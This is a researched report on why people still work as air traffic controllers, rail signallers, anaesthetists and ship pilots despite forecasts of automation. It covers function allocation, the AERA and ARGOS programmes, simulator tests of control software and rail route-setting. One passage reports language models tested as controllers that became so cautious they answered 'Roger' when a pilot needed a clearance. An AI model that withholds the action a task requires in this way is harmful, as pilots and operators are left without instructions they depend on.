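# Why human operators persisted in safety-critical jobs long forecast for automation

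## Four jobs and the forecasts that machines would take them

Air traffic controllers, rail signallers, anaesthetists and ship pilots operate safety-critical systems, meaning that they control or supervise a hazardous process in real time and have authority over it. Engineers have automated parts of all four jobs, since the nineteenth century in the case of railways, and for decades forecasters have expected machines to take over more or all of the work. People still do all four jobs. Other jobs with comparable responsibilities, including that of flight engineer, disappeared over the same period, so a general reluctance to trust machines with lives cannot fully explain why these four remain.

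### What the four operators do

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile *Air Traffic Controllers*, most work in semi-dark rooms, watching aircraft as points of light on a radar screen, while tower controllers mostly look out of the window. Controllers decide the order, height and heading of aircraft, usually handling several at once, and instruct the pilots by radio. An error can put two airliners with hundreds of people aboard on the same runway or too close together in the air.

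A rail signaller sees on a panel or screen which sections of track hold trains, decides the order in which trains pass through a junction, and sets the points and signals for each route. A system called the interlocking prevents the signaller from setting conflicting routes, so in normal running most mistakes cause only delays. In degraded mode, when equipment has failed and fallback procedures apply, the signaller may have to authorise a driver by radio to pass a red signal, and a mistake can then cause a collision.

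The process an anaesthetist controls is a single patient. The anaesthetist watches the patient, the surgery, and monitors showing heart rhythm, blood pressure, blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide. The anaesthetist decides how deep the anaesthesia should be and how to keep the airway open, then acts directly by injecting drugs and setting the ventilator. A patient without oxygen can suffer brain damage within minutes. In some countries, including the United States, specialist nurses do much of this work.

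A ship pilot is a local mariner who boards a ship to guide it through the last miles into port or a difficult strait. Many ports have compulsory pilotage, which legally requires ships to take a licensed local pilot. The pilot reads the water, traffic, radar and chart, allows for wind and tide, and gives helm and engine orders to a crew the pilot may have met ten minutes earlier. In most waters the ship's master remains in command, so two people share authority. Errors can cause groundings, oil spills and damage to bridges.

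### Levels of automation and Fitts's list

The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a panel report on air traffic control, defines automation as a device or system that does, partly or fully, something a person used to do. What counts as automation therefore changes over time. A car's electric starter counted while drivers still knew the hand crank, but it no longer does. The report also reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it provides decision support by offering options or a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the machine acts. This is a clear case of supervisory control, in which a machine acts and a person watches and can step in. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores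 the person.

A single scale of automation is too coarse for a whole job, because a machine may gather all of the information and make none of the decisions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Each can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Radar automates most of a controller's sensing but none of the deciding. A ventilator automates the action of breathing for the patient, at settings the anaesthetist chooses.

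The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended that the level of automation in decision-making depend on how uncertain the consequences are. Passing an aircraft from one controller to the next is predictable, and a computer can do it. An instruction to an aircraft is less predictable, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly, so the report recommended lower levels of automation for such tasks. This was advice to designers, and it does not establish whether the industries limited automation for that reason.

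The best-known attempt to divide work between people and machines is half a century older and also comes from air traffic control. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, advised a US government board on the control system of the future. Paul Fitts and nine fellow psychologists judged that people surpassed the machines of the day in six respects:

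- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines, they thought, surpassed people in five:

- responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- doing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
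- reasoning deductively, including computation
- doing many things at once

Fitts added that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build, and the list of abilities in which people surpass machines has since shrunk. Computers overtook people at storing information long ago and now recognize many kinds of pattern at least as well as people do.

The list has had critics for most of its history. Some object that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because automating one part of a job changes what the rest of it demands. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defended the list as a simple theory that captures the main regularity: tasks should be automated where the machine outperforms the person and left to people otherwise. They also granted that it leaves out safety, economics and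 the organisation around the job. If the list covered everything relevant, the survival of the four jobs would just mean that people still do the work better. Most of the rival explanations start from something the list omits.

Fitts's conclusions about monitoring have held up better than the list. He concluded that people who must watch an automatic system for long periods grow bored and inattentive, and that a monitor who has not been following the traffic cannot make a sensible decision when the machine fails. He therefore wanted machines to check people, and to make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. He pointed out that railways had long worked this way, with men expediting the trains and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. Yet in 1997 the National Research Council still saw the controller's future role largely as monitoring and supervising the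 automation and taking over when it failed, the kind of work Fitts thought people did worst.

### Three measures of persistence

Whether a job has persisted depends on which of three measures one uses. Headcount is the number of people who do the job. Task share is the proportion of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting that people still perform. Authority is the right to make the final decision. Suppose a railway closes twenty signal boxes, each with one signaller on duty, and moves their work to a control centre where four signallers supervise software that sets the routes. Headcount has fallen by four fifths and task share has fallen by perhaps more, but a signaller still makes the final decision about every train.

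The number of air traffic controllers in the US, by contrast, has barely changed in two decades, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that satellite-based equipment now lets each controller handle more traffic. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* put the number at 23,410. The May 2011 edition of the same survey put it at 23,580, a difference within the sampling error, and the May 2023 edition put it at 22,310, about 5 per cent lower.

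### What forecasters predicted

Fitts considered four possible futures for air traffic control, ranging from fully automatic control with no human operators to people still doing most of the critical tasks with better displays and computers. Fitts expected human beings to keep "intensive duties" for many years, so the earliest careful forecast for any of these jobs was that people would keep doing them. Bolder expectations followed, including the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan in the 1980s to automate the control of aircraft en route. By 1997 the National Research Council thought that new tools could replace the controller's planning and decision-making, but that automation was still far from doing the whole job, especially detecting its own failures and responding to them.

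The usual expectation has been that signalling would need fewer people, working in larger control centres, and that machines would take over dosing from anaesthetists. Neither is a forecast that the job would disappear. The prediction for ship pilots is more radical, because promoters of crewless ships would remove the bridge crew to whom a pilot gives orders.

The most famous estimates are from *The Future of Employment*, in which Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) gave each of 702 US occupations a probability of computerisation. They called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk.

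| Job | Closest occupation scored | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Air traffic controllers | 0.11 |
| Rail signaller | Railroad brake, signal and switch operators | 0.83 |
| Anaesthetist (doctor) | Physicians and surgeons | 0.0042 |
| Anaesthetist (nurse) | Registered nurses | 0.009 |
| Ship pilot | Captains, mates and pilots of water vessels | 0.27 |

Three of the four jobs were rated low risk. The signaller's score was high, but it comes from a US category that matches the job poorly, consisting largely of yard and train crew who couple wagons and throw switches. Dispatchers outside the emergency services, arguably a closer match, scored 0.96.

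Frey and Osborne made the scores in two steps. With a group of machine-learning researchers they first labelled 70 occupations by hand, giving a 1 if they thought that current equipment, with enough data, could do every task in the job, and a 0 if not. Doctors and nurses were in this group, both with a 0. The other occupations in the table were not, so their scores are inferences. For every occupation the two researchers then took nine ratings from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of job characteristics. Three ratings concern perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped working space), two concern creativity (originality, fine arts) and four concern social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others). A statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, estimated from the 70 labelled cases how the labels varied with the ratings. For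 any occupation it yields a number *f*, which the logistic function converts into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of zero means even odds, and higher values mean a more automatable job.

Frey and Osborne tested the model a hundred times, each time fitting it to half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This score measured agreement with their own hand labels, because the later automation that could have tested the forecasts had not yet happened. The model's results also differed from some of the labels. The group had marked waiters as not automatable, but the model gave them a 0.94 probability of automation.

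The larger limitation here is that none of the nine ratings concerns the consequences of an error. Nuclear reactor operators scored 0.95, close to telephone operators at 0.97. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that they estimated what technology could do and did not estimate how many jobs would be lost. They also scored only the automation of entire occupations, so their scores do not cover a job that loses half its tasks but keeps its workers.

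The period covered by Frey and Osborne's forecast has not quite ended. They wrote of "perhaps a decade or two", and Osborne's lecture slides gave the date as 2030. The controllers' low score fits their steady headcount. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) matched 70 occupations on the wider list to US employment figures for 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in the high-risk group and 6 per cent in the moderate-risk group, while low-risk occupations did better. Telemarketers fell by 51 per cent and switchboard operators by 47 per cent. However, the high-risk average counts all 36 occupations equally, including fashion and other models, whose numbers rose by 131 per cent. Without them, the average fall would be about 6 per cent, the same as in the moderate-risk group. The scores therefore separate low-risk jobs from the rest to some degree, but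 do little to distinguish high risk from moderate risk. The 36 occupations do not include railway signal operators, so the study does not test the one high score in the table above.

Few careful forecasters predicted that these four jobs would vanish outright. The question is therefore why people have kept so much of the work, and nearly all of the authority, at stages where machines could plausibly have taken over.

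### Five explanations

Frey and Osborne named several obstacles to automation that they left out of their model, including the price of labour relative to machines, regulation, and political resistance. Adding liability and rare events gives five possible explanations for why operators remained, each with an observable consequence.

Certification is the regulatory explanation. A regulator approves a safety-critical system based on a safety case, the documented argument and evidence that the system is safe enough to operate. The worse a failure would be, the stronger the evidence must be. The safety case is easier to make when it includes a human backstop, a person who is expected to catch the machine's failures. The National Research Council panel warned that software reliability is extremely difficult to estimate, which suggests how hard the case is to make without a human backstop. If certification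 keeps operators in place, the same technology should run without them wherever the rules require less evidence.

The liability explanation is that employers and manufacturers keep a person in charge because someone must be held responsible for an accident, and they don't want it to be them. This would explain why operators keep their authority after machines take over most of their tasks. If it is right, operators should be replaced sooner where the law makes the system's owner pay for an accident regardless of who erred.

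The argument from rare events is that machines handle the situations their designers foresaw and people handle the rest. The panel's example was a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control centre with a digger, an event no reliability analyst would have modelled. If this argument is right, incident records should show operators rescuing such situations often enough to outweigh the errors they introduce. They may not, since the same panel said controllers are weak at noticing unexpected, infrequent events.

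The labour-politics explanation is that operators kept their jobs through the bargaining power of unions and professional bodies, which can strike, lobby and control entry to the work. If this is right, employers with the same equipment should keep more operators where the operators are well organised, and should cut jobs soon after the operators lose a dispute.

Finally, the savings may be too small to justify automation. At the median pay of $148,080 reported by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the country's 24,000 controllers together earn roughly $3.5 billion a year, but that cost is spread over every flight they handle. If so, automation should arrive first where an operator's pay is a large part of the cost of each flight or crossing, such as at a quiet airfield or on a small ferry, even if the technology works no better there.

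Certification and rare events will be the hardest two explanations to tell apart, because regulators who require a human backup will usually cite rare events as the reason. They are distinguishable only where a machine has a long record of handling such events and the regulator still requires a human.

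## Air traffic control: what was automated and what was not

Engineers have worked for more than fifty years on automating en route control, the handling of aircraft cruising between airports. Machines now do most of the tracking and record-keeping, but a controller still decides what each aircraft should do. En route control looks like the easiest part of a controller's job to automate because the aircraft follow routes filed in advance and transmit their own positions, and the basic rule is numerical: two aircraft must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

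### The en route control loop

A control centre divides its airspace into sectors, and one or two controllers run each sector. The controllers and their equipment carry out the same seven steps for every aircraft that crosses it.

| Step | What machines do | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Locate each aircraft and label it on the screen | Watches the traffic |
| Flight data | Store the flight plan and send it to each sector in turn | Enters changes of route or height |
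| Conflict detection | Project flight paths and flag pairs that may come too close | Judges the warnings and looks for conflicts the software missed |
| Choice of resolution | Check a manoeuvre the controller has thought of, in some systems | Decides which aircraft to turn, climb, descend or slow down |
| Clearance (the instruction to the pilot) | Carry a text message, where datalink exists | Composes the instruction and issues it, mostly by voice |
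| Readback | Very little | Listens to the pilot repeat the instruction and corrects mistakes |
| Handover | Pass the aircraft's track and flight plan to the next sector | Agrees the transfer and gives the pilot the new radio frequency |

Surveillance and flight data processing were automated first. *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024), a memoir by a former engineer at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes how controllers in the United States once identified radar echoes by placing plastic markers called shrimp boats on a horizontal screen. A computer system that came into operation in 1973 matched each echo to its flight plan and displayed the two together. Controllers kept the shrimp boats as the fallback for a computer failure.

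Conflict detection is harder because the software must predict where aircraft will be. It projects each aircraft's path some minutes ahead from its position, planned route, likely rate of climb and the forecast wind, then compares that path with every other. The further ahead it projects, the larger the error, since winds differ from the forecast and pilots start their climbs at different moments. Allowing a wider margin for this error catches more real conflicts but also produces more false warnings. The projection also depends on what controllers enter. If a controller clears an aircraft to a new height by radio and does not enter the change, the software keeps projecting the old path.

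Controllers still make the decisions. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the British air traffic control company NATS and academic partners, reported that no system in use anywhere automates those decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and flag conflicts but do not suggest how to resolve them. The paper's claim is slightly too broad, because some tools for spacing out arrivals do recommend speeds. In terms of the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, machines acquire nearly all the information and do much of the analysis, while people select almost every action.

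People also carry out the action, but for a different reason. Most clearances are given by voice, so one person has to speak them and another has to hear them correctly, which is why the pilot reads each one back. A clearance that can be sent as data doesn't need a person to write it.

### AERA and the Advanced Automation System

The United States tried to automate the decision as well. Studies in 1973 considered which of the controller's tasks a computer could take over, and the work grew into the Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA) programme. In the first of its three phases, AERA 1, the computer would predict flight paths and warn of conflicts. AERA 2 would add proposed resolutions for the controller to accept or refuse. In AERA 3 the computer would resolve the conflicts itself, which would have moved en route control from decision support to near the top of Sheridan's ten-level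 scale.

AERA became part of the National Airspace System Plan, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) drew up in 1981, the year the government dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers. In the 1985 version, the FAA promised AERA 2 and 3 by 2000. In a passage that Nelson quotes, it also promised "dramatic service improvements" and lower costs to the taxpayer.

The programme needed new computers. The en route centres used mainframes from the IBM 360 family, and the approach facilities around airports had separate, more primitive equipment. The FAA planned to replace both with a single platform, the Advanced Automation System, and to merge about 180 approach facilities into some 23 new centres. Each phase of AERA would then follow as software on that platform, so the most ambitious piece of automation depended on a very large procurement succeeding first.

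AERA 3 also needed something to catch the computer's mistakes. *Back To The Future*, which Domogala wrote for the international controllers' federation, includes extracts from Nelson's memoir, in which he recalls that the development of TCAS played a large role in the concept. TCAS is onboard equipment that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. AERA's designers supposed that it could take over the last-minute protection that controllers had provided. Domogala objects that TCAS is not nearly reliable enough to carry responsibility for separation. The federation has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the objection is sound as far as it goes, because engineers designed TCAS as a last resort for when separation has already failed, not as a routine safeguard. The plan in any case kept some large approach facilities, with controllers in them, as backups.

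The evidence is mixed on whether the FAA meant to employ fewer controllers, as the technology suggests it did. Officials in 1988 denied any plan to cut them, but Domogala writes that the project had initially assumed a drastic reduction. Both may be right if the assumption had been dropped or had become politically unwise by 1988.

In 1994 the government cancelled the Advanced Automation System, despite a favourable benefit-cost analysis, and AERA 3 lost the platform it was meant to run on. Nelson discussed the failure with other participants and found no consensus on its cause. Many colleagues blamed a "big bang" approach that tried to replace too much at once. Nelson doubts that explanation and puts more weight on the effects of the failure, after which the en route and approach systems diverged and modernisation ran nearly two decades behind the original schedule. Some IBM 360 hardware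 was still in use in the later 1990s.

Little of AERA reached controllers. By 1989 the FAA had replaced the old mainframes with a new computer, the Host, which performed the same functions. The main product of the AERA research was a conflict detector, the User Request Evaluation Tool, which US en route centres adopted around the turn of the century. It warns of conflicts and lets a controller test a manoeuvre before issuing it, which is roughly AERA 1 and a small part of AERA 2.

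The AERA programme ended before any regulator could examine AERA 3 and refuse it, or any trial in live traffic could expose a situation it could not handle. It therefore does not prove that a computer cannot do a controller's work, though it is often treated as proof. Its history supports a more mundane explanation, which the usual lists of reasons tend to omit. Replacing the equipment of a system that can never shut down is slow and expensive, and automation that depends on new equipment may be delayed for decades.

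### ARGOS at Maastricht

The nearest successor to AERA is ARGOS, a system that engineers are developing at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre. EUROCONTROL is an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, and the centre controls the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the centre's current aids only detect conflicts, whereas ARGOS is meant to work out conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones, and carry them out on its own under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

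Maastricht's plan differs from AERA's. *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, a set of slides by Hendrickx, the centre's head of development, compares two routes to full automation. On the first, engineers automate more and more functions in all situations, as AERA's three phases would have done. This inevitably leads to a stage where the machine makes most of the decisions and people monitor it, which Fitts warned against in 1951. Maastricht chose the second route, which starts with full automation in a restricted set of simple situations and then widens the set. The computer would handle basic traffic entirely, while the controller would stay in charge of complex traffic, with more help.

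The engineers require more separation between aircraft further into the future, when predictions are less accurate. A solution must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead.

ARGOS would also replace the voice steps of the loop. The computer would send a clearance by datalink, then check a change of height against the altitude the crew had selected, which the aircraft transmits to the ground, and a change of route against the path computed on board. This is arguably better than a readback, because a pilot can repeat an instruction correctly and then set the wrong number. It would also bring basic traffic close to closed-loop control, in which the measured result of one action is used automatically to adjust the next.

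Automating only basic traffic spares controllers long spells of monitoring, but the software must still hand control back when a situation becomes complex. The weak point is likely to be the boundary between basic and complex situations. Hendrickx listed the ability to categorise a situation as basic or not among the more advanced requirements. If the software treats a complex situation as basic, no controller is handling the traffic who could notice the error. If it detects the change late, a controller receives the traffic when taking over is hardest.

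The 2023 slides showed ARGOS as a prototype, at version 2.19. In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues called it the closest any system had come to automating controllers' decisions, but reported that it was not yet in operation. They also noted that it relies on heuristics (hand-designed rules of thumb) rather than recent AI techniques. Maastricht, meanwhile, handled a record 677,010 flights in the summer of 2025 and was recruiting over 100 new controllers, according to AVweb's *EUROCONTROL MUAC Handles Record Summer Traffic*.

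### Putting machines through a controller's training course

Carvell and colleagues blame part of the slow progress on researchers' habit of simplifying the problem until their preferred technique can solve it. Their own project, Bluebird, instead put software through a version of the course that NATS gives new trainees. Bluebird is a collaboration between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

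Human trainees take a five-month course, in which they work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway and instructors grade them on six competencies. The researchers rebuilt the exercises in a computer model of British airspace and kept four of the competencies: safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. They left out communication and human factors, so the software sent its instructions directly to the simulator instead of speaking to a pilot.

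Two programs took the test. Hawk follows rules that the team drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the planned waypoints and heights of all the aircraft to look for safe and efficient paths. Each program controlled three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then used all the reports to grade each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

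Such grades are only useful if instructors agree with one another. The researchers tested this by mixing recordings of human trainees with recordings of the programs and having at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both figures were far higher than those from randomly shuffled scores, though two instructors could still differ over a particular run. The instructors were about as consistent on machines as on people, so an unfamiliar style of control does not seem to have confused them.

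| Program and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk improved quickly. In the first round, some aircraft left the sector at the wrong height, and the assessor found its plans short-term. The team changed the rules so that Hawk detected conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance, and seven months later it was graded satisfactory in everything but safety. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, because the paper mentions only three assessment exercises, and the second round probably reused the ones that had led to the first round's criticisms.

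Hawk failed on safety even though the assessor found that it had never let two aircraft come too close. It had kept aircraft separated but had not met the stricter standard of ensuring separation, which trainees learn from the start. Under that standard, the instructions a controller has already given must be enough to keep the aircraft apart even if no more follow, whatever the wind, the pilots' reaction times or other uncertainties.

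Suppose one aircraft is level at 33,000 feet and the pilot of another, at 31,000 feet, asks to climb to 35,000 across its path. A controller who expects a brisk climb could clear the second aircraft all the way up. If it climbs as expected, separation is kept because it is well above the first aircraft by the time their paths cross. If the pilot is slow to start, it may be passing through 33,000 feet at that moment. To ensure separation, the controller clears it only to 32,000 feet at first, then clears the rest of the climb once the two have passed. The aircraft might well miss each other either way, but only the second method is safe if the radio fails before they pass.

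The assessor counted six times when Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe clearance. Falcon also had no losses of separation, but in several situations it had not ensured safety. If the researchers had measured only how close the aircraft came, they would have recorded none of these failures. An optimiser is especially prone to this fault because it looks for the most efficient path, and a fail-safe clearance usually gives up some efficiency. The fault may be fixable. Carvell and colleagues are trying to express the instructors' standard as numerical objectives, and a program that can search thousands of alternatives could in principle check whether each would stay safe if an aircraft climbed slowly or lost its radio. As of August 2025, though, the better of two purpose-built programs had not met the safety standard of a beginners' course, even though the test did not include spoken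 communication.

### Language models as controllers

In August 2026, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested language models on controllers' radio communication in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*. They transcribed the 36 radio exchanges from a light aircraft's sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay and gave the pilot's side to nine models, which had to supply the controller's replies. The flight involved ground, tower and approach controllers, so the test did not cover en route control.

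A tenth model, GPT-5.5, scored a selection of the replies from 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for using callsigns properly and for brevity, but about 2.1 for operational correctness, meaning whether the instruction was right. GPT-5.4, the best overall, scored 2.86 on correctness. The automated judge was harsher than a human expert, who rescored 180 of the replies and gave them 3.79 for correctness where the judge had given 2.89. The expert could see the judge's scores, however, and may have been influenced by them. Both the expert and the judge scored correctness lowest.

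Longer instructions did not help. The most detailed prompt made the models so cautious that they answered "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance. Each such reply stayed in the conversation and made another more likely. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, most of the loss disappeared.

This is weak evidence about what AI can do in a control room, because it rests on one flight and newer models have since surpassed all nine that were tested. The models also had no radar picture, no live weather and no information about other traffic beyond the text. A human controller would have had to guess as well, and the researchers think further progress depends on connecting models to live data. The finding more likely to last is that fluency was a poor guide to whether an instruction was right in these tests, which matters because people tend to trust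 someone who sounds like a controller.

### SMART and the demand for controllers

In the autumn of 2026 the FAA introduced a nationwide AI planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which operates outside the control loop. According to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*, it analyses airline schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict traffic flows and conflicts before flights depart, and recommends routes and departure times. The FAA launched it around Washington on 21 September and extended it to all 22 en route centres on 10 November.

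Recommendations from the FAA's AI system pass through several people. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities, where local management decides whether to adopt them. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), the Washington specialists validate the advice, but local controllers make the final decision. In both accounts a person can reject the advice, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

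The effect so far is small. The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time in total. The tool covered only part of the country in its first weeks, so these figures are a poor guide to what it might save nationally.

Checking each recommendation does not validate the tool itself. In October more than two dozen lawmakers asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before it went nationwide. The FAA expanded it after 50 days. In a letter on 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive information proving that the agency had validated the system properly (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). The FAA says SMART does not feed information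 directly into the air traffic control system, and gave the same reason for ruling it out as a cause of a nationwide ground stop that month. If so, a bad recommendation would cause delay before it caused danger, and keeping the planning tool separate from the control loop provides much of the protection that would otherwise require stricter validation.

None of this has reduced the demand for controllers. In its August 2025 workforce plan, the FAA planned to hire at least 8,900 by the end of 2028, more than a third of the country's present total. Many would replace people who retire or leave. SMART combines roughly 200 data streams, including controller staffing, so when a facility is short of people, the software plans traffic around the shortage.

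## Rail signalling: automatic safety logic, human signallers

An air traffic controller both keeps aircraft apart and decides their order. British railways separated those two tasks in the nineteenth century. The interlocking, logic that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes, keeps trains apart, while a signaller decides which train goes first and manages disruption. Since about 1989, software has made many of the signaller's routine decisions in some control centres. Yet Network Rail, which owns and runs Britain's main railway infrastructure, employs about as many signallers as it did in 2011, when it planned to cut their number by two thirds.

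### One junction, two layers

A signalling system divides the railway into sections and normally allows only one train into each at a time. Suppose a main line and a branch meet at a junction and share one track from there towards a terminus. An express on the main line is three minutes late and will now reach the junction at the same time as a punctual local train from the branch. Red signals protect the junction on both lines.

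The signaller decides to send the express first and requests its route by selecting the signals where the route begins and ends. The interlocking checks that the track ahead is clear and that no conflicting route is set. It then moves the points, confirms their position, locks them and allows the main-line signal to change to green. If the signaller also requests the branch route, the branch signal stays red until the express has cleared the junction.

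Many interlockings detect trains with track circuits, which pass a small current through the rails. When a train's wheels divert the current, the section registers as occupied. A loss of power has the same effect, so most faults stop trains instead of letting them collide. Dangerous faults still happen. *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a page by Britain's rail regulator, gives the Clapham Junction accident of December 1988 as an example. Engineers therefore work to numerical limits on how often an interlocking may fail dangerously.

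Equipment that fails safely still creates work for the signaller. When a faulty track circuit shows an empty section as occupied, the interlocking holds the signal at red, and the signaller has to confirm that the line is clear before authorising the driver to pass the signal.

The interlocking does not determine which train should go first, since either order is safe. If the local goes first, the express might wait two minutes at the junction and lose another six behind a train that stops at every station. If the express goes first, the local might lose three minutes. The express should probably go first, but perhaps not if the local's driver is due to take another train out of the terminus, or if the express would have to wait for a platform anyway.

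### From levers to Automatic Route Setting

The engineer John Saxby patented an interlocking between points and signals in 1856, and Parliament made interlocking compulsory on passenger lines in 1889, according to *Signal Boxes* (Minnis, 2016). In the early, purely mechanical form, pulling a lever moved metal bars that blocked the levers for any conflicting route. Rods and wires connected the levers to the points and signals, so the signaller had to work nearby. The signaller learned of approaching trains through coded bell signals from the next box.

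Push-button panels arrived in the 1950s. Motors moved the points, and track circuits showed each train as red lights on a diagram, so a signaller no longer had to see the trains and could control a much larger area. In the 1980s British Rail put the diagram on computer screens and added Automatic Route Setting (ARS), software that sets routes from the timetable. In *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (2010), a doctoral thesis partly funded by Network Rail, Balfe found ARS in 11 signalling centres. Lever frames and panels remained in use elsewhere.

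In the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, the panels automated most of the sensing and the physical part of acting, and ARS automated much of the analysis and the choice of action. On an ordinary day, a British signaller with ARS therefore already works at the level of automation that AERA was meant to give en route controllers but never did.

### What ARS does when trains run late

ARS uses the day's timetable to set the route ahead of each train as it enters the area. When two trains need the same track, it estimates the delay each order would cause, gives more weight to some trains than to others, and sets the route with the least weighted delay. In the junction example, suppose the express counts double. Sending the local first delays the express by 8 minutes, or 2 × 8 = 16 weighted minutes. Sending the express first delays the local by 3 minutes, or 1 × 3 = 3 weighted minutes,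 so ARS sends the express first. The real calculation uses more factors, including each train's later movements, and ARS repeats it every ten seconds.

The signallers whom Balfe interviewed thought that ARS worked well when trains ran to time but made poor decisions when they did not. One reason is that it lacks information. If the express breaks down short of the junction, ARS can keep giving it priority and hold the local behind a train that cannot move, until the signaller notices and takes the express out of automatic control. ARS also had no information about temporary speed restrictions. One signaller described how a heavy freight train gained priority as its delay grew, until it crossed in front of several passenger trains and made them all brake.

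ARS also used outdated weights, which engineers had chosen in the late 1980s, before the industry adopted a punctuality measure that counts a regional train as on time if it arrives less than five minutes late. A signaller working to that measure might let one train lose four minutes to save another from losing six, but ARS took no account of the threshold. Changing the data required extensive testing and cost so much that many known faults remained. If planners in a distant office left one code out of a train's timetable entry, ARS did not recognise the train and the signaller had to route it by hand.

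Trains run late every day, so these complaints are poor evidence that people are needed for rare events. They describe software that handled a common situation badly because it had incomplete data and old settings, and better software could presumably correct much of that. Driverless metros avoid many of these choices because similar trains follow one another along a closed line.

A harder problem was that signallers could not tell what ARS would do next. It made each decision only when it set the route, so there was no plan to display. Many signallers restrained it with reminders, which are on-screen markers that block any route to or from a signal. Reminders are mainly meant to protect closed track and the people working on it, but they were also the quickest way to stop ARS from sending the wrong train. The one signaller who called ARS fully predictable worked at a centre where it followed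 the timetable and did not try to resolve conflicts.

### An experiment with three levels of automation

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson measured what the automation contributes by having six signallers work the same half-hour of traffic three times on a training simulator. All came from a large London signal box and had worked there for at least five years. In the manual condition, they set every route themselves. In the middle condition, they could also set up "auto-routes", which send every arriving train down the same fixed path until the signaller cancels them. In the third, they had ARS. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to send trains around it.

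The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored each run against the timetable. An observer recorded what the signallers did, including how long they used the trackerball that sets routes and how long they sat back and watched.

| | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, normal running | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload, platform closed | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
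| Timetable score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Trackerball use per 15 minutes | 389 seconds | 185 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Sitting back and watching per 15 minutes | 22 seconds | 236 seconds | 365 seconds |

Signallers reported the lowest workload with ARS, but it also rose most steeply with ARS when the platform closed, roughly doubling. They had been watching and suddenly had to take part. This resembles what Fitts feared for people who monitor machines, though in a mild form, since the signallers coped and even then reported less work than in the other two conditions.

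Timetable scores were only three points higher with ARS than with the much simpler auto-routes. The difference was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers scored higher with auto-routes. Results did vary less between signallers with ARS. These findings suggest that a railway can get most of the benefit by buying cheap automation.

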